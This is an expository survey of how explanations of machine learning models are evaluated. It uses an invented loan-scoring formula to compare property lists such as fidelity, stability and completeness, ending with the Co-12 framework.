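# What makes an explanation of an AI model good: proposed properties, their overlaps, and attempts to combine them

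## What it means to judge an explanation of a model

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning research that tries to show people how a trained model works or why it produced a particular output. The field exists because most high-performing models are black boxes. People with access can see the inputs and outputs, but the computation between them depends on thousands or millions of learned numbers, too many for a person to follow. Researchers have developed a large and growing number of tools for producing explanations, but have made less progress on determining when an explanation is good. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with such tools. Fifteen said they had encountered the problem of not knowing how to check an explanation's quality, and eight either had not tested whether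 their explanations matched the model or had assumed that they did. The sample is small, and people who like explanations may have been more likely to respond.

### Models, explanations and explanation methods

A model is a function, usually written f, that takes an input x, made up of features such as a person's income and debts, and returns an output f(x), such as "approve" or "refuse". An explanation is information that a person receives about how the model works or why it produced an output. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), a review of 361 papers, adds that the information must be in terms a human can understand. An explanation method is the procedure that produces explanations. One method can produce thousands of explanations of varying quality, so judging the method does not establish how good any single explanation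 is. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) instead reserves "explanation" for the procedure and calls its output the "explanans".

Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation covers the whole model, while a local one covers a single output, such as a decision to refuse someone a loan.

A small invented lender makes the main forms concrete. Its model computes a score from three features, with income and debt counted in tens of thousands of pounds:

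score = 2 × income + years in current job − 3 × debt

The model approves a loan at 8 points or more. An applicant earns £30,000, owes £10,000 and has held her job for two years. Her score is 6 + 2 − 3 = 5, so the model rejects her application. Real lending models are much more complicated, but this formula is short enough for a reader to check every explanation against what the model actually does.

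A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its importance to the output. One common recipe, which Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) set out in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, is to remove a feature and record how far the output moves:

importance of feature j = f(x) − f(x without j)

It is unclear what "without" means for a feature like income. If removing a feature means setting it to zero, the applicant's income gets +6, her time in the job +2 and her debt −3, so only debt counts against her. If it means substituting the value for an average applicant, who earns £40,000, owes £10,000 and has four years in the job, then income gets −2, time in the job −2 and debt 0, so debt contributes nothing to the refusal. Both calculations are correct. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list this choice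 of reference point among five often unstated assumptions in attribution methods, and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They also cite an earlier comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

A rationale is a subset of the features given as the reason for the output, without numbers, such as "income and time in the job" in this example. Rationales are common when the input is text. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language models, defines them as "snippets that support outputs". If the lender's model also received a letter from a former landlord as input, the rationale might be the sentence about missed rent.

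A surrogate is a simpler model trained to imitate the original and used to explain it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) calls the original the "teacher" and traces the idea to 1990s programs, such as TREPAN, that extracted rules or decision trees from neural networks. For the lender, a surrogate could be a single rule: approve anyone who earns at least £40,000. A surrogate's fidelity is the agreement between its outputs and the model's, so if the rule and the model agree on 90 of 100 applicants, its fidelity is 90%. Even so, the rule leaves out debt, which the model uses. Surrogates can also be local. A straight line that fits a complicated model badly overall may fit it well near one input, as *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) shows with a toy example.

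*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a widely used method that approximates a model with a simpler surrogate. LIME creates many altered copies of an input, runs the model on each, and fits a small linear model to the results, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. It then shows the user the linear model's weights. LIME therefore builds a surrogate and delivers a feature attribution. These forms of explanation can overlap, and they are best taken as descriptions of what a person receives.

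A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that would have given a different output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a lender that tells an applicant it refused her because she earns £30,000 and would have accepted her at £45,000. The invented model would also accept its applicant at £45,000, because that income raises the score to 8. Clearing the debt or spending three more years in the job would also be enough. Wachter and colleagues accept that there will usually be several counterfactuals and that the smallest change is not always the most helpful, because some things are easier for a person to change than others. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) makes a practical case for counterfactuals. Telling a refused mortgage applicant that her credit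 score was too low doesn't give her a next step, but a counterfactual does, provided the bank has not changed its model before she reapplies.

Other forms include the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, and studies of a network's internal parts. Feature attribution was still the most common choice in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, where about 71% of the 34 respondents used it.

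### Why an odd-looking explanation is hard to read

A reader can test explanations of the invented lender because the formula is on the page. Nobody has a usable formula for a real neural network, so nobody has the correct explanation, called the ground truth, to compare others against. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues separate two meanings of the term: which features really make a borrower likely to default, and which features actually influence the model's output, sensibly or not. An explanation of a model should be judged by the second. If debt is an excellent predictor of default but the model ignores it, an explanation that stresses debt is wrong, even if it sounds reasonable to a banker.

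Ribeiro and colleagues built a case in which they knew what the model was using. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using only 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. LIME's explanation for a husky misclassified as a wolf highlighted the snow.

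That explanation is accurate, though someone expecting to see ears and a muzzle could easily dismiss it as broken. The fault lies in the classifier. The explanation is also useful when shown properly. The experimenters gave 27 graduate students ten of the classifier's predictions, eight right and two wrong, first without explanations and then with them. Before seeing the explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. All of the students had taken a graduate course in machine learning, so the result may not carry over to people unfamiliar with spurious correlations.

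The students could trust what they saw because the experimenters had arranged the answer in advance. Ordinarily a viewer has only the picture and faces four possibilities:

| What the classifier uses | What the explanation highlights | How it looks | Is the explanation accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The animal | The animal | Sensible | Yes |
| The animal | The snow | Odd | No |
| The snow | The snow | Odd | Yes |
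| The snow | The animal | Sensible | No |

Dembinsky and colleagues lay out the same combinations and mark only one, a sound model with an accurate explanation, as a case where judging by appearances leads to the right conclusion. The most dangerous row is probably the last, where a flawed explanation hides a flawed model. This is plausible, since Nauta and colleagues cite work in which heatmaps that supposedly explained image classifiers closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and has no connection with the classifier.

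Experiments on the model do not fully remove the ambiguity. The obvious check is to delete the highlighted region and see whether the output changes, but the deleted part of a photograph has to be replaced with something, and the resulting image may be unlike any in the training data. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) reported in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that every empirical test they could think of had this problem. They could not tell whether a drop in score was due to the altered data, the model or the attribution method.

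### Anecdotal evidence and the three levels of evaluation

For a long time, researchers usually judged explanations by inspecting a few convincing-looking, possibly hand-picked examples by eye, which is called anecdotal evidence. As the table above implies, this evidence is weak because inspection can only show whether an explanation looks sensible. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method and found that 33% relied on anecdotal evidence alone and only 22% included a study with users.

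In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) described the prevailing standard as "you'll know it when you see it" and proposed replacing it with three levels of evaluation. Later reviews still use these levels as a starting point.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations by having experts use them in a real task. A lender might have its loan officers decide actual cases with and without explanations, then count how many of the model's errors they catch in each condition. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the result with how much human-written explanations help on the same task. This level directly tests whether an explanation serves its purpose, but it costs the most.

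Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simplified task. The experimenter can show people two explanations and ask which is better, give them an explanation and a new applicant's details and ask what the model will decide, or ask what would have to change for the model to decide differently. These tasks do not all measure the same thing. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes an online survey in which 148 people saw up to six explanations of how a network had recognised an animal and picked at most two favourites. One method, ProtoPNet, received 1,045 ranking points, against 763 and 643 for its two rivals. But for several animals, the favourites tended to match the body parts respondents had already named as important, such as the stripes of a tiger. Such preferences are evidence of what people expect to see. Asking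 respondents to predict the model's next output would have come closer to testing whether they had learned anything about the network.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. It measures quality with a computed proxy, such as the number of features an explanation mentions or the fidelity of a surrogate. Proxies are easy to compute and repeatable, and they suit methods that are not ready to test with users. But they assume that the number tracks something people need, so Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once experiments with humans have validated the kind of model or measure being used. Much of the field has used proxies without first running such experiments. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By that count, 56% claimed to test whether explanations reflect the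 model, and 11% included a user study.

### Several parts, and matters of degree

The three levels specify who or what judges an explanation, but not what makes it good. Everyday talk of "explainable" and "interpretable" models suggests a yes-or-no property, and Nauta and colleagues observe that the research literature often presents it that way too. Rejecting this view can mean two different things, which are easy to confuse.

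One claim is that explanation quality has several parts. An explanation may be accurate about the model yet too long to read, and a single verdict can't capture both facts. The other claim is that quality is a matter of degree. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask two questions that roughly match these claims. Their question about degree is whether all the models that researchers label interpretable are equally interpretable. Their question about different kinds of merit is how anyone would compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few typical examples.

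An explanation's quality could vary by degree even if it consisted of a single property. For example, an evaluator could rank surrogate models by fidelity alone, so that one with 93% fidelity would rank above one with 90%.

A judgement of an explanation can also consist of several requirements that are each pass or fail. Sundararajan and colleagues propose two such requirements, or axioms, for attribution methods. Sensitivity requires that if an input differs from the reference input in only one feature, and the model's outputs for the two inputs differ, that feature receives a non-zero attribution. Implementation invariance requires identical attributions for any two models that always give identical outputs, even if they are built differently. One counterexample is enough for a method to fail an axiom. Suppose the lender's model stopped awarding extra points for income above £50,000. A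 method that looks only at the effect of a tiny change in income would give zero attribution to the income of someone earning £60,000, although that income raised her score far above what it would have been at zero. Such a method fails sensitivity even if its attributions for other applicants are right.

A scheme can also mix yes-or-no judgments with degrees. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026), which studies explanations of software failures and not of models, describes quality as multi-dimensional and scores it on six yes-or-no criteria. An explanation passes the readability criterion, for example, if a standard formula puts it at a US school grade of 12 or below. The grade is a matter of degree, but the cut-off turns it into a yes or no. Adding up the six answers gives a total from 0 to 6, so the overall score is again a matter of degree. Whether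 a quality looks all-or-nothing can therefore depend on how someone chose to score it.

Nauta and colleagues call explainability multi-faceted and non-binary. They divide it into twelve properties, the Co-12 set, each of which an explanation can satisfy to a greater or lesser extent. One property is whether an explanation is true to the model, and another is whether it fits what people already believe. These two are easy to confuse in the husky photograph example.

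## Earlier lists of desirable properties and their overlapping names

Nauta and colleagues assembled their twelve properties from earlier lists, grouping terms that seemed to describe the same thing. Those lists came from philosophers who wanted to know why scientists prefer one theory to another, engineers building programs that had to justify their advice, and, later, machine learning researchers trying to turn neural networks into readable rules. The same words recur across the lists, often with different meanings.

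### Philosophical precedents

The best-known precedent is Kuhn's (1977) list of criteria for choosing between scientific theories. Critics had said that he reduced this choice to mob psychology, and he replied in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* that scientists share at least five criteria. A theory should be accurate, meaning that its consequences agree with existing experiments and observations. It should be consistent, both internally and with other accepted theories. It should have broad scope, explaining more than the facts that prompted it. It should be simple, bringing order to phenomena that would otherwise look unrelated, and it should be fruitful, leading to new findings.

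Kuhn did not think these criteria alone could settle a choice, because each is imprecise and they can conflict. One of his examples is the choice between Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy and Copernicus's Sun-centred astronomy. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the accepted physics of the time relied on a stationary Earth to explain how stones fall and how water pumps work. Simplicity favoured Copernicus only when measured by the number of circles needed to explain the general pattern of a planet's motion. Copernicus needed one per planet and Ptolemy needed two, but predicting a planet's position took about as much calculation in either system. Two astronomers who both valued simplicity could therefore disagree about which system was simpler. People who evaluate explanations of AI models now have the same problem with "fidelity" and several other terms.

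The philosophers Petri Ylikoski and Jaakko Kuorikoski moved the question from theories to explanations in *Dissecting Explanatory Power* (2010). They distinguished five dimensions on which one explanation can be better than another:

- non-sensitivity, or how well the explanation holds up when background conditions change
- precision about what it explains
- factual accuracy
- integration with other knowledge
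- cognitive salience, or how easily people can follow it

They justified these dimensions by treating understanding as the ability to answer what-if questions. By that standard, "each £10,000 of debt subtracts three points" is a good explanation of the invented lender's model, because it holds for every applicant and anyone can use it to work out the effect of a different debt. The dimensions are partly independent, so one explanation can be better than another on some and worse on others, with neither better overall.

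Some machine learning researchers have borrowed directly from philosophy. In *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) propose three criteria for feature attributions: low sensitivity, high faithfulness and low complexity. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, and they connect it to the philosophical view that an explanation should capture what is relevant. They argue for low complexity because people cannot process much information at once.

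Their argument for low sensitivity is less direct. They start from the idea that an explanation should change in proportion to changes in what it explains, and conclude that it should change little when the input changes slightly. These requirements differ, because an explanation that never changed would have low sensitivity but would not reflect changes in the model. Their formal definition avoids most of this conflict by comparing an input only with nearby inputs that receive the same output.

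### Lists for expert systems

Engineers based their lists on experience building expert systems, which are programs that give advice by applying knowledge that people have written down, often as if–then rules. Developers learned from early examples such as MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, that paraphrasing the program's chain of reasoning did not make it easy for users to understand.

Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, set out nine requirements, based on studies of how people explain things to each other and on their own experience with such systems. The first, fidelity, is that an explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning, or users will have no grounds to trust it. They rule out text that a programmer writes in advance, because the program will change and nobody can guarantee that the text will still match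 it. The explanation facility must compose its text from the same knowledge that the program uses to solve problems.

Several of the other requirements concern conversation. The explainer should draw on multiple sources of knowledge, such as definitions of terms and a record of what the program did. It should produce natural, coherent text (naturalness), answer follow-up questions (responsiveness) and be able to explain the same point in more than one way (flexibility). It should also take into account the user's knowledge and goals and what it has already told them, which Moore and Paris call sensitivity. The remaining three requirements matter mainly to the people who build and maintain the system, who should be able to add new types of question (extensibility) and adapt the explainer to new subject areas (portability). The explainer should also learn from its interactions with users.

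In 1993, William Swartout and Johanna Moore published a shorter list for what they called second-generation expert systems: fidelity, understandability, sufficiency (the system contains enough knowledge to answer users' questions), low construction overhead and efficiency. The last two concern the resources needed to build and run the system, and researchers still disagree about whether such properties belong on the list. Nauta and colleagues leave out running time and construction overhead because neither directly affects the quality of an explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues include efficiency because people want methods they can conveniently apply.

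### Lists for trained models

An expert system's designers could aim for fidelity by making the explainer read from the program's own knowledge, whereas a trained neural network has no such readable source. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, reviewed methods for extracting if–then rules from trained networks and warned that neural networks might not realise their full potential without some explanation capability. Nicolaus Copernicus University's *Understanding the data*, a web page that cites the survey, lists the main points on which these methods differ: expressive power (the types of rule a method can produce), translucency (whether the method analyses the network's individual nodes) and the quality of the extracted rules. Rule quality is divided into accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility.

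Separating accuracy from fidelity is especially useful. Accuracy is how often the rules correctly predict an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, and fidelity is how often they agree with the network. Suppose a network is right about 95% of borrowers and the extracted rules agree with it on 90%. The rules must then be right about at least 85%, since they disagree with the network in only 10% of cases. If the network is right about only 60% of borrowers, rules with the same 90% fidelity will be right about between 50% and 70%. In the second case the rules predict poorly, mostly because the network they describe does.

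Rules can also have high fidelity but be too long to read, so comprehensibility is listed separately. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik introduced TREPAN, which queries a network and builds a decision tree from its outputs. They reported that the trees were comprehensible and had high fidelity to the networks.

Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Marko Bohanec drew up a longer list in 2018, and Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning brought it to a wide audience. The textbook's chapter *Properties of Explanations* begins with four properties of explanation methods. Expressive power and translucency have roughly the same meanings as in rule extraction. Portability is the range of models a method can explain, and algorithmic complexity is the amount of computation it needs. The other nine properties belong to individual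 explanations:

| Property | Question for the evaluator |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How well does the explanation predict new data? |
| Fidelity | How closely does it approximate the model's predictions? |
| Consistency | How similar are the explanations of different models that do the same task and predict alike? |
| Stability | How similar are the explanations of similar inputs to one model? |
| Comprehensibility | How well do people understand it? |
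| Certainty | Does it reflect how confident the model is? |
| Degree of importance | Does it show which of its parts matter most? |
| Novelty | Does it reflect whether the input is unlike the training data? |
| Representativeness | How many inputs does it cover? |

At least six of the thirteen names were already in use for rule extraction. The additions reflect newer methods, many of which explain one prediction at a time, so an evaluator can check whether similar inputs get similar explanations. According to the chapter, nobody knows how to measure all of these properties correctly. It describes comprehensibility as extremely important to get right but hard even to define, partly because it depends on the audience.

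Dembinsky and colleagues object that some of these items are not qualities of an explanation. They consider accuracy a measurement of the underlying model. They see certainty and novelty as extra information that a user might want, and so as closer to explanations in their own right. This seems correct for novelty. A warning that an applicant is unlike anyone in the training data would help a loan officer, but an account of the model's calculation would be just as true without it.

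Tim Miller's 2019 review of research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science focused on the people who receive explanations. He found that they usually ask why one thing happened instead of another, that they pick one or two causes out of many, and that probabilities matter less to them than causes. He also described explanation as a social exchange. A refused loan applicant, for example, probably wants to know why the lender refused her instead of approving her. If the lender had offered her a smaller loan, she would have a different question, and a different answer might help her.

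These findings are about how people explain things to each other, and do not establish that an explanation with these features is accurate. But later authors turned several of these features into properties. Nauta and colleagues cite Miller to support contrastivity, the extent to which an explanation allows comparison with other outcomes, and to support keeping explanations short and relevant to the user.

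The lists appear to conflict on probabilities. *Properties of Explanations* describes information about the model's certainty as very useful, while Miller doubted that probabilities help, because people estimate them badly. Nauta and colleagues reduce the conflict by separating confidence in the model's prediction from confidence in the explanation, and find opinion divided only about confidence in the explanation.

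### One property under many names

*Properties of Explanations* lists stability, a property with unusually many other names. An explanation is stable if it does not change substantially when the input changes slightly, unless the model's prediction also changes a lot. Nauta and colleagues call this continuity. So do Dembinsky and colleagues, to avoid confusion with the robustness of the model itself, though they also write of explanations being "stable or reliable". Bhatt and colleagues measure the opposite, sensitivity, so a lower score is better. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, prefer robustness, and note that other papers may call the same property "stability" or even "fidelity".

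Some authors do not give the property a separate name. *Components and Properties of Good Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models’ Decisions*, from the Slovak research institute KInIT, follows two taxonomies from 2021 and places the property under clarity, because people will find explanations inconsistent if they differ between two similar inputs that the model treated alike. Clarity here also includes being unambiguous, so a clarity score could reflect either quality.

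Faithfulness has the same problem on a larger scale. Of the 30 earlier reviews that Dembinsky and colleagues compare, 16 organise their metrics by named properties. Six of those call closeness to the model "fidelity", five call it "faithfulness" and three, including the two that use Co-12, call it "correctness". Someone looking for relevant work has to know all of these terms. Subhash and colleagues compiled a list of key terms from recent conference papers and searched Google Scholar for each one.

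The table below sets the main synonyms beside the other meanings that some of the same words carry.

| What the evaluator judges | Names for it | Other meanings of these names |
|---|---|---|
| How little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly | Stability (*Properties of Explanations*); continuity (Nauta and colleagues); robustness (Subhash and colleagues); low sensitivity (Bhatt and colleagues) | Sensitivity: adapting to the user, or giving credit to a feature that changes the output |
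| How accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning | Faithfulness (Subhash and colleagues); correctness (Nauta and colleagues); soundness (KInIT); fidelity (Moore and Paris) | Fidelity: matching outputs |
| How closely an explanation reproduces the model's outputs | Fidelity (*Properties of Explanations*); output-completeness (Nauta and colleagues) | Fidelity: matching reasoning |
| How much of the model's reasoning an explanation covers | Completeness (KInIT); reasoning-completeness (Nauta and colleagues) | Completeness: attributions that add up to the change in output |
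| Whether repeated runs give the same explanation | Consistency (Dembinsky and colleagues); part of stability (*Properties of Explanations*) | Consistency: similar explanations for different models |
| How short or simple an explanation is | Compactness (Nauta and colleagues); parsimony (Dembinsky and colleagues); low complexity (Bhatt and colleagues) | Complexity: the computation a method needs |
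| How well an explanation fits what people believe | Plausibility (Dembinsky and colleagues); coherence (Nauta and colleagues) | Coherence: agreement between explanation methods |

Synonyms are mostly an inconvenience, since a reader who knows that continuity and stability are the same property can translate between them. A word with two meanings is more likely to mislead, because the reader has no reason to check which one is meant.

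### One name for several properties

Whether inconsistency is a fault depends on which meaning of consistency is used. LIME creates its altered copies of an input at random, so two runs on the same applicant can give different weights. This is a fault, because neither the applicant nor the model has changed. But suppose the lender trains a second model that uses savings instead of debt and makes nearly the same decisions. Accurate explanations of the two models should differ. A method that gave both models the same explanation would be consistent in the cross-model sense, but it would be wrong about at least one of them.

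*Properties of Explanations* defines consistency across models but notes this difficulty, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Different models can reach similar predictions by different routes, so it concludes that high consistency is desirable only if the models rely on similar relationships. Dembinsky and colleagues reject the cross-model meaning as a general requirement and require only that repeating an explanation give identical results. Nauta and colleagues put both meanings under one heading. One version they cite applies only to models that follow the same reasoning path. That condition avoids the savings-and-debt problem but is hard to apply, because an evaluator would need to know how the models reason before judging the explanations meant to reveal it.

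Completeness usually means how much of the model an explanation covers. KInIT, like Nauta and colleagues, describes it as telling "the whole truth" about the model. For feature attributions, it can also mean an arithmetic check that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a reference input. Dembinsky and colleagues group this check with an equivalent one called "summation-to-delta".

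The lender's refused applicant shows how much the two meanings differ. With zero as the reference, her attributions for income, time in the job and debt are +6, +2 and −3. They add up to 5, which is her score minus the reference score of 0. With the average applicant as the reference, her attributions are −2, −2 and 0. They add up to −4, which is her score of 5 minus the average applicant's 9. Both explanations pass the check perfectly, but the second doesn't show that the model uses debt, one of its three features.

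Nauta and colleagues split completeness into two parts. Reasoning-completeness is the extent to which an explanation describes the model's internal workings. Output-completeness is the extent to which it accounts for the model's output, including how well it agrees with the model's predictions. A surrogate trained only to copy outputs can have very high output-completeness while revealing nothing about the model's internal workings. *EXCODER* (2026), a study of explanations for time-series classifiers, uses the Co-12 names and tests output-completeness in yet another way. It uses preservation and deletion checks, in which an evaluator keeps or removes the parts of the input that the explanation highlights and observes what happens to the prediction.

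*EXCODER* also assesses coherence by how well explanation methods agree with each other, whereas Nauta and colleagues define coherence as agreement with people's background knowledge and beliefs. Agreement between methods is easier to compute, but it is weak evidence of either plausibility or accuracy. Dembinsky and colleagues cite a warning that methods can share biases and assumptions. For example, two heatmaps might agree only because both trace outlines.

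Some papers use "sensitivity" for a desirable property and others for a flaw. Bhatt and colleagues treat it as a fault to minimise. Moore and Paris consider it a virtue, because they use the word to mean adapting an explanation to its user. Sundararajan and colleagues' sensitivity axiom requires a method to give some credit to any feature that alone changes the output.

One method can satisfy both the axiom and the demand for low sensitivity, although the two sound contradictory. Suppose the refused applicant earned £31,000 instead of £30,000. With zero as the reference, her income attribution would rise from 6 to 6.2 and the other two would stay the same, so the explanation would barely change. The method also satisfies the axiom on this model, because a feature gets a non-zero attribution whenever changing it alone from its reference value changes the score. One paper could truthfully report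 that this method "satisfies sensitivity" and another that it has "low sensitivity", and both statements would count in the method's favour.

### Two fidelity scores that cannot be compared

The ambiguity of "fidelity" directly affects published scores. Moore and Paris require an explanation to come from the same knowledge that the system used to reach its answer, while the rule-extraction tradition defines fidelity as agreement between a surrogate's outputs and the model's. A surrogate that always matched the model's outputs would have perfect fidelity under the second definition but would still fail Moore and Paris's requirement.

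Dembinsky and colleagues define fidelity as reflecting the model's true reasoning, but they also include metrics that compare only a surrogate's outputs with the model's. Another group of metrics compares how the surrogate and the model justify their outputs, for example by checking whether the same features are most important in each. They found 34 publications that proposed versions of the output comparison and only three that proposed versions of the justification comparison. A surrogate's fidelity score is therefore more likely to refer to outputs, but a reader cannot assume that it does.

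In an invented example, two papers each propose a surrogate for the lender's model and test it on the same five applicants. Paper A's surrogate approves anyone who earns at least £40,000, and Paper B's approves anyone whose income exceeds their debt by at least £40,000. Income and debt are in tens of thousands of pounds, and importance is the size of the attribution, with zero as the reference.

| Income | Years in job | Debt | Model's score and decision | Model's two most important features | Rule A | Rule B |
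|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 5, refuse | Income, debt | Refuse | Refuse |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 11, approve | Income, years | Approve | Approve |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 9, approve | Income, years | Approve | Refuse |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 7, refuse | Years, income | Refuse | Refuse |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 7, refuse | Income, debt | Approve | Approve |

Paper A defines fidelity as agreement with the model's decisions. Its rule matches the model's decisions for four of the five applicants, so it reports a fidelity of 80%. Paper B defines fidelity as the share of the model's two most important features that the surrogate also uses, averaged over the applicants. This is a simplified version of the comparisons Dembinsky and colleagues describe. Rule B uses income and debt, so it scores 100% on the first and last applicants and 50% on the other three, and Paper B reports the average, a fidelity of 70%.

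A reader who sees only the two percentages will conclude that rule A is ten points better. Applying each definition to both rules gives a different picture:

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model's decisions | 80% | 60% |
| Overlap with the model's important features | 50% | 70% |

Rule A leads by 20 points on the first definition, and rule B leads by 20 on the second. The ten-point gap between the published figures measures neither lead. One kind of score also can't be converted into the other, because how often a rule matches the model's decisions does not determine which features it uses. To compare the rules, someone would have to go back to the applicants and run both tests on both rules.

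### What the confusion costs

Subhash and colleagues identify two problems. The first is that researchers cannot rigorously compare explanation methods when the same word stands for different quantities, as with the two lending rules. A careful reader can catch the difference by checking the formulas, if both papers print them. It is easier to miss when the reader sees only the name and the number, as in an abstract or a table that collects results from many papers.

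The second problem affects claims about what people need. Subhash and colleagues contrast a loan applicant looking for something to change with a scientist studying a model that predicts how proteins interact. If the applicant acts on a feature in the explanation, the decision should change, so a feature that doesn't belong there could waste months of effort. The scientist can use her own knowledge to rule out false leads, but a missing feature might hide a discovery. Both could reasonably ask for a "faithful" explanation, but the applicant mainly needs everything in it to be true, while the scientist mainly needs it to include everything important, so a method chosen for one could easily fail the other.

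A demand for "robust" explanations is just as open. Subhash and colleagues separate five kinds of robustness according to what the evaluator changes:

- the input, by small general changes
- the input, by changes that someone has designed to alter the explanation
- a particular attribute of the input, such as a person's gender
- the model
- the settings of the explanation method

If a regulator required the lender's explanations to be robust without specifying which of these meanings it intended, the lender could comply by showing that an extra £100 of income hardly changes the attributions. The regulator would still not know whether a different setting in the explanation software would change the main reason given for refusing the same applicant.

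## The view that quality is a profile of twelve properties

A regulator could avoid that problem by fixing one name for each property and requiring a separate result for each. Nauta and colleagues propose roughly this for the whole field. They want evaluators to report how far an explanation satisfies each of the twelve Co-12 properties, instead of declaring a model explainable or not. Their position combines a list of properties with a claim about how to report results, and adding or removing a property would not affect that claim.

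### How Nauta and colleagues built the set

Nauta and colleagues started from conceptual literature, which argues about what makes an explanation good rather than introducing a new method. It included Miller's review, the survey of rule extraction by Andrews and colleagues, and Swartout and Moore's list for expert systems. Nauta and colleagues aimed to cover as many of the properties in this literature as possible, keep overlap in meaning between them small, and group different terms for the same property.

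These aims conflict, because covering more properties lengthens the list and grouping terms shortens it. The final list therefore depends on judgement. Nauta and colleagues merged stability and robustness into continuity, but kept correctness separate from coherence because several authors had warned that evaluators confuse the two. They kept completeness as one property, although evaluators test its two parts in different ways, so a list of thirteen would have been just as defensible.

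Later authors have revised the set of twelve. Němeček, Krutský and colleagues (2025) note in *XAI Desiderata* that another group extended the set to 17. *A Taxonomy for Design and Evaluation of Prompt-Based Natural Language Explanations* (2025) adapts the set into 15 characteristics for explanations that language models write, and renames covariate complexity "comprehensibility". Dembinsky and colleagues leave context and confidence out of their catalogue.

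Nauta and colleagues sort the properties by whether they mainly concern an explanation's content, its presentation or its user:

| Group | Property | What the evaluator judges |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | How truthfully the explanation reflects the model (faithfulness) |
| Content | Completeness | How much of the model's reasoning or output it accounts for |
| Content | Consistency | Whether identical inputs get identical explanations |
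| Content | Continuity | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations (stability) |
| Content | Contrastivity | How well it distinguishes this outcome from other possible outcomes |
| Content | Covariate complexity | How hard its features, and the interactions between them, are to understand |
| Presentation | Compactness | How short it is |
| Presentation | Composition | How clear its format and organisation are |
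| Presentation | Confidence | Whether it includes probability information, and how accurate that is |
| User | Context | How relevant it is to the user's needs and expertise |
| User | Coherence | How well it fits existing knowledge and beliefs (plausibility) |
| User | Controllability | How far the user can correct it or interact with it |

### Content

A heatmap method fails on correctness if it produces much the same heatmap whatever the model has learned. One way to test for this is to train a model on data built around a known distinguishing feature. In an example that Nauta and colleagues cite, researchers generated pictures of flowers in which only the colour of one part separated the classes, trained a classifier on them, and checked whether explanations highlighted that part. The evaluator should first confirm that the classifier is almost perfectly accurate, since otherwise it may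 not have learned to use the intended feature.

An explanation can be correct but incomplete. A heatmap that marks one relevant pixel may be right about that pixel but is unlikely to account for the model's decision. A preservation check, which keeps only the highlighted part of the input, can measure output-completeness. Reasoning-completeness is harder to score, although the lender's full formula has all of it. Researchers mostly determine how reasoning-complete an explanation will be when they choose its type, and they then compare types in words.

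Two runs of LIME on the same applicant may give different main reasons, which is a failure of consistency. An evaluator can repeat the explanation and measure how much the most important features overlap. A common measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If one run names income and debt and another names income and time in the job, the similarity is 1/3. Evaluators have also used this measure to compare explanations of models trained from different random starting points, but a low score may then mean only that the models make predictions differently.

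Researchers usually test continuity by changing an input slightly, confirming that the model's output has hardly changed, and comparing the two explanations. ProtoPNet, a part-prototype classifier, is a clear example of a model that fails on continuity. Part-prototype classifiers compare patches of a picture with example parts learned in training, called prototypes, and show the user which ones matched. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023) goes through the twelve properties for these models. It describes an experiment in which researchers compressed pictures or added noise too faint for people to notice, and ProtoPNet's similarity scores dropped drastically.

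Contrastivity is about why the model gave this output and not another. If a photograph shows a cat beside a dog, and a method highlights the same area to explain both the "cat" score and the "dog" score, the heatmaps don't show how the model distinguishes the two. An evaluator can measure the distance between heatmaps for different classes, and a larger distance is better. In a stricter test, the evaluator generates an explanation for the class with the lowest predicted probability and counts how often the heatmap is not empty.

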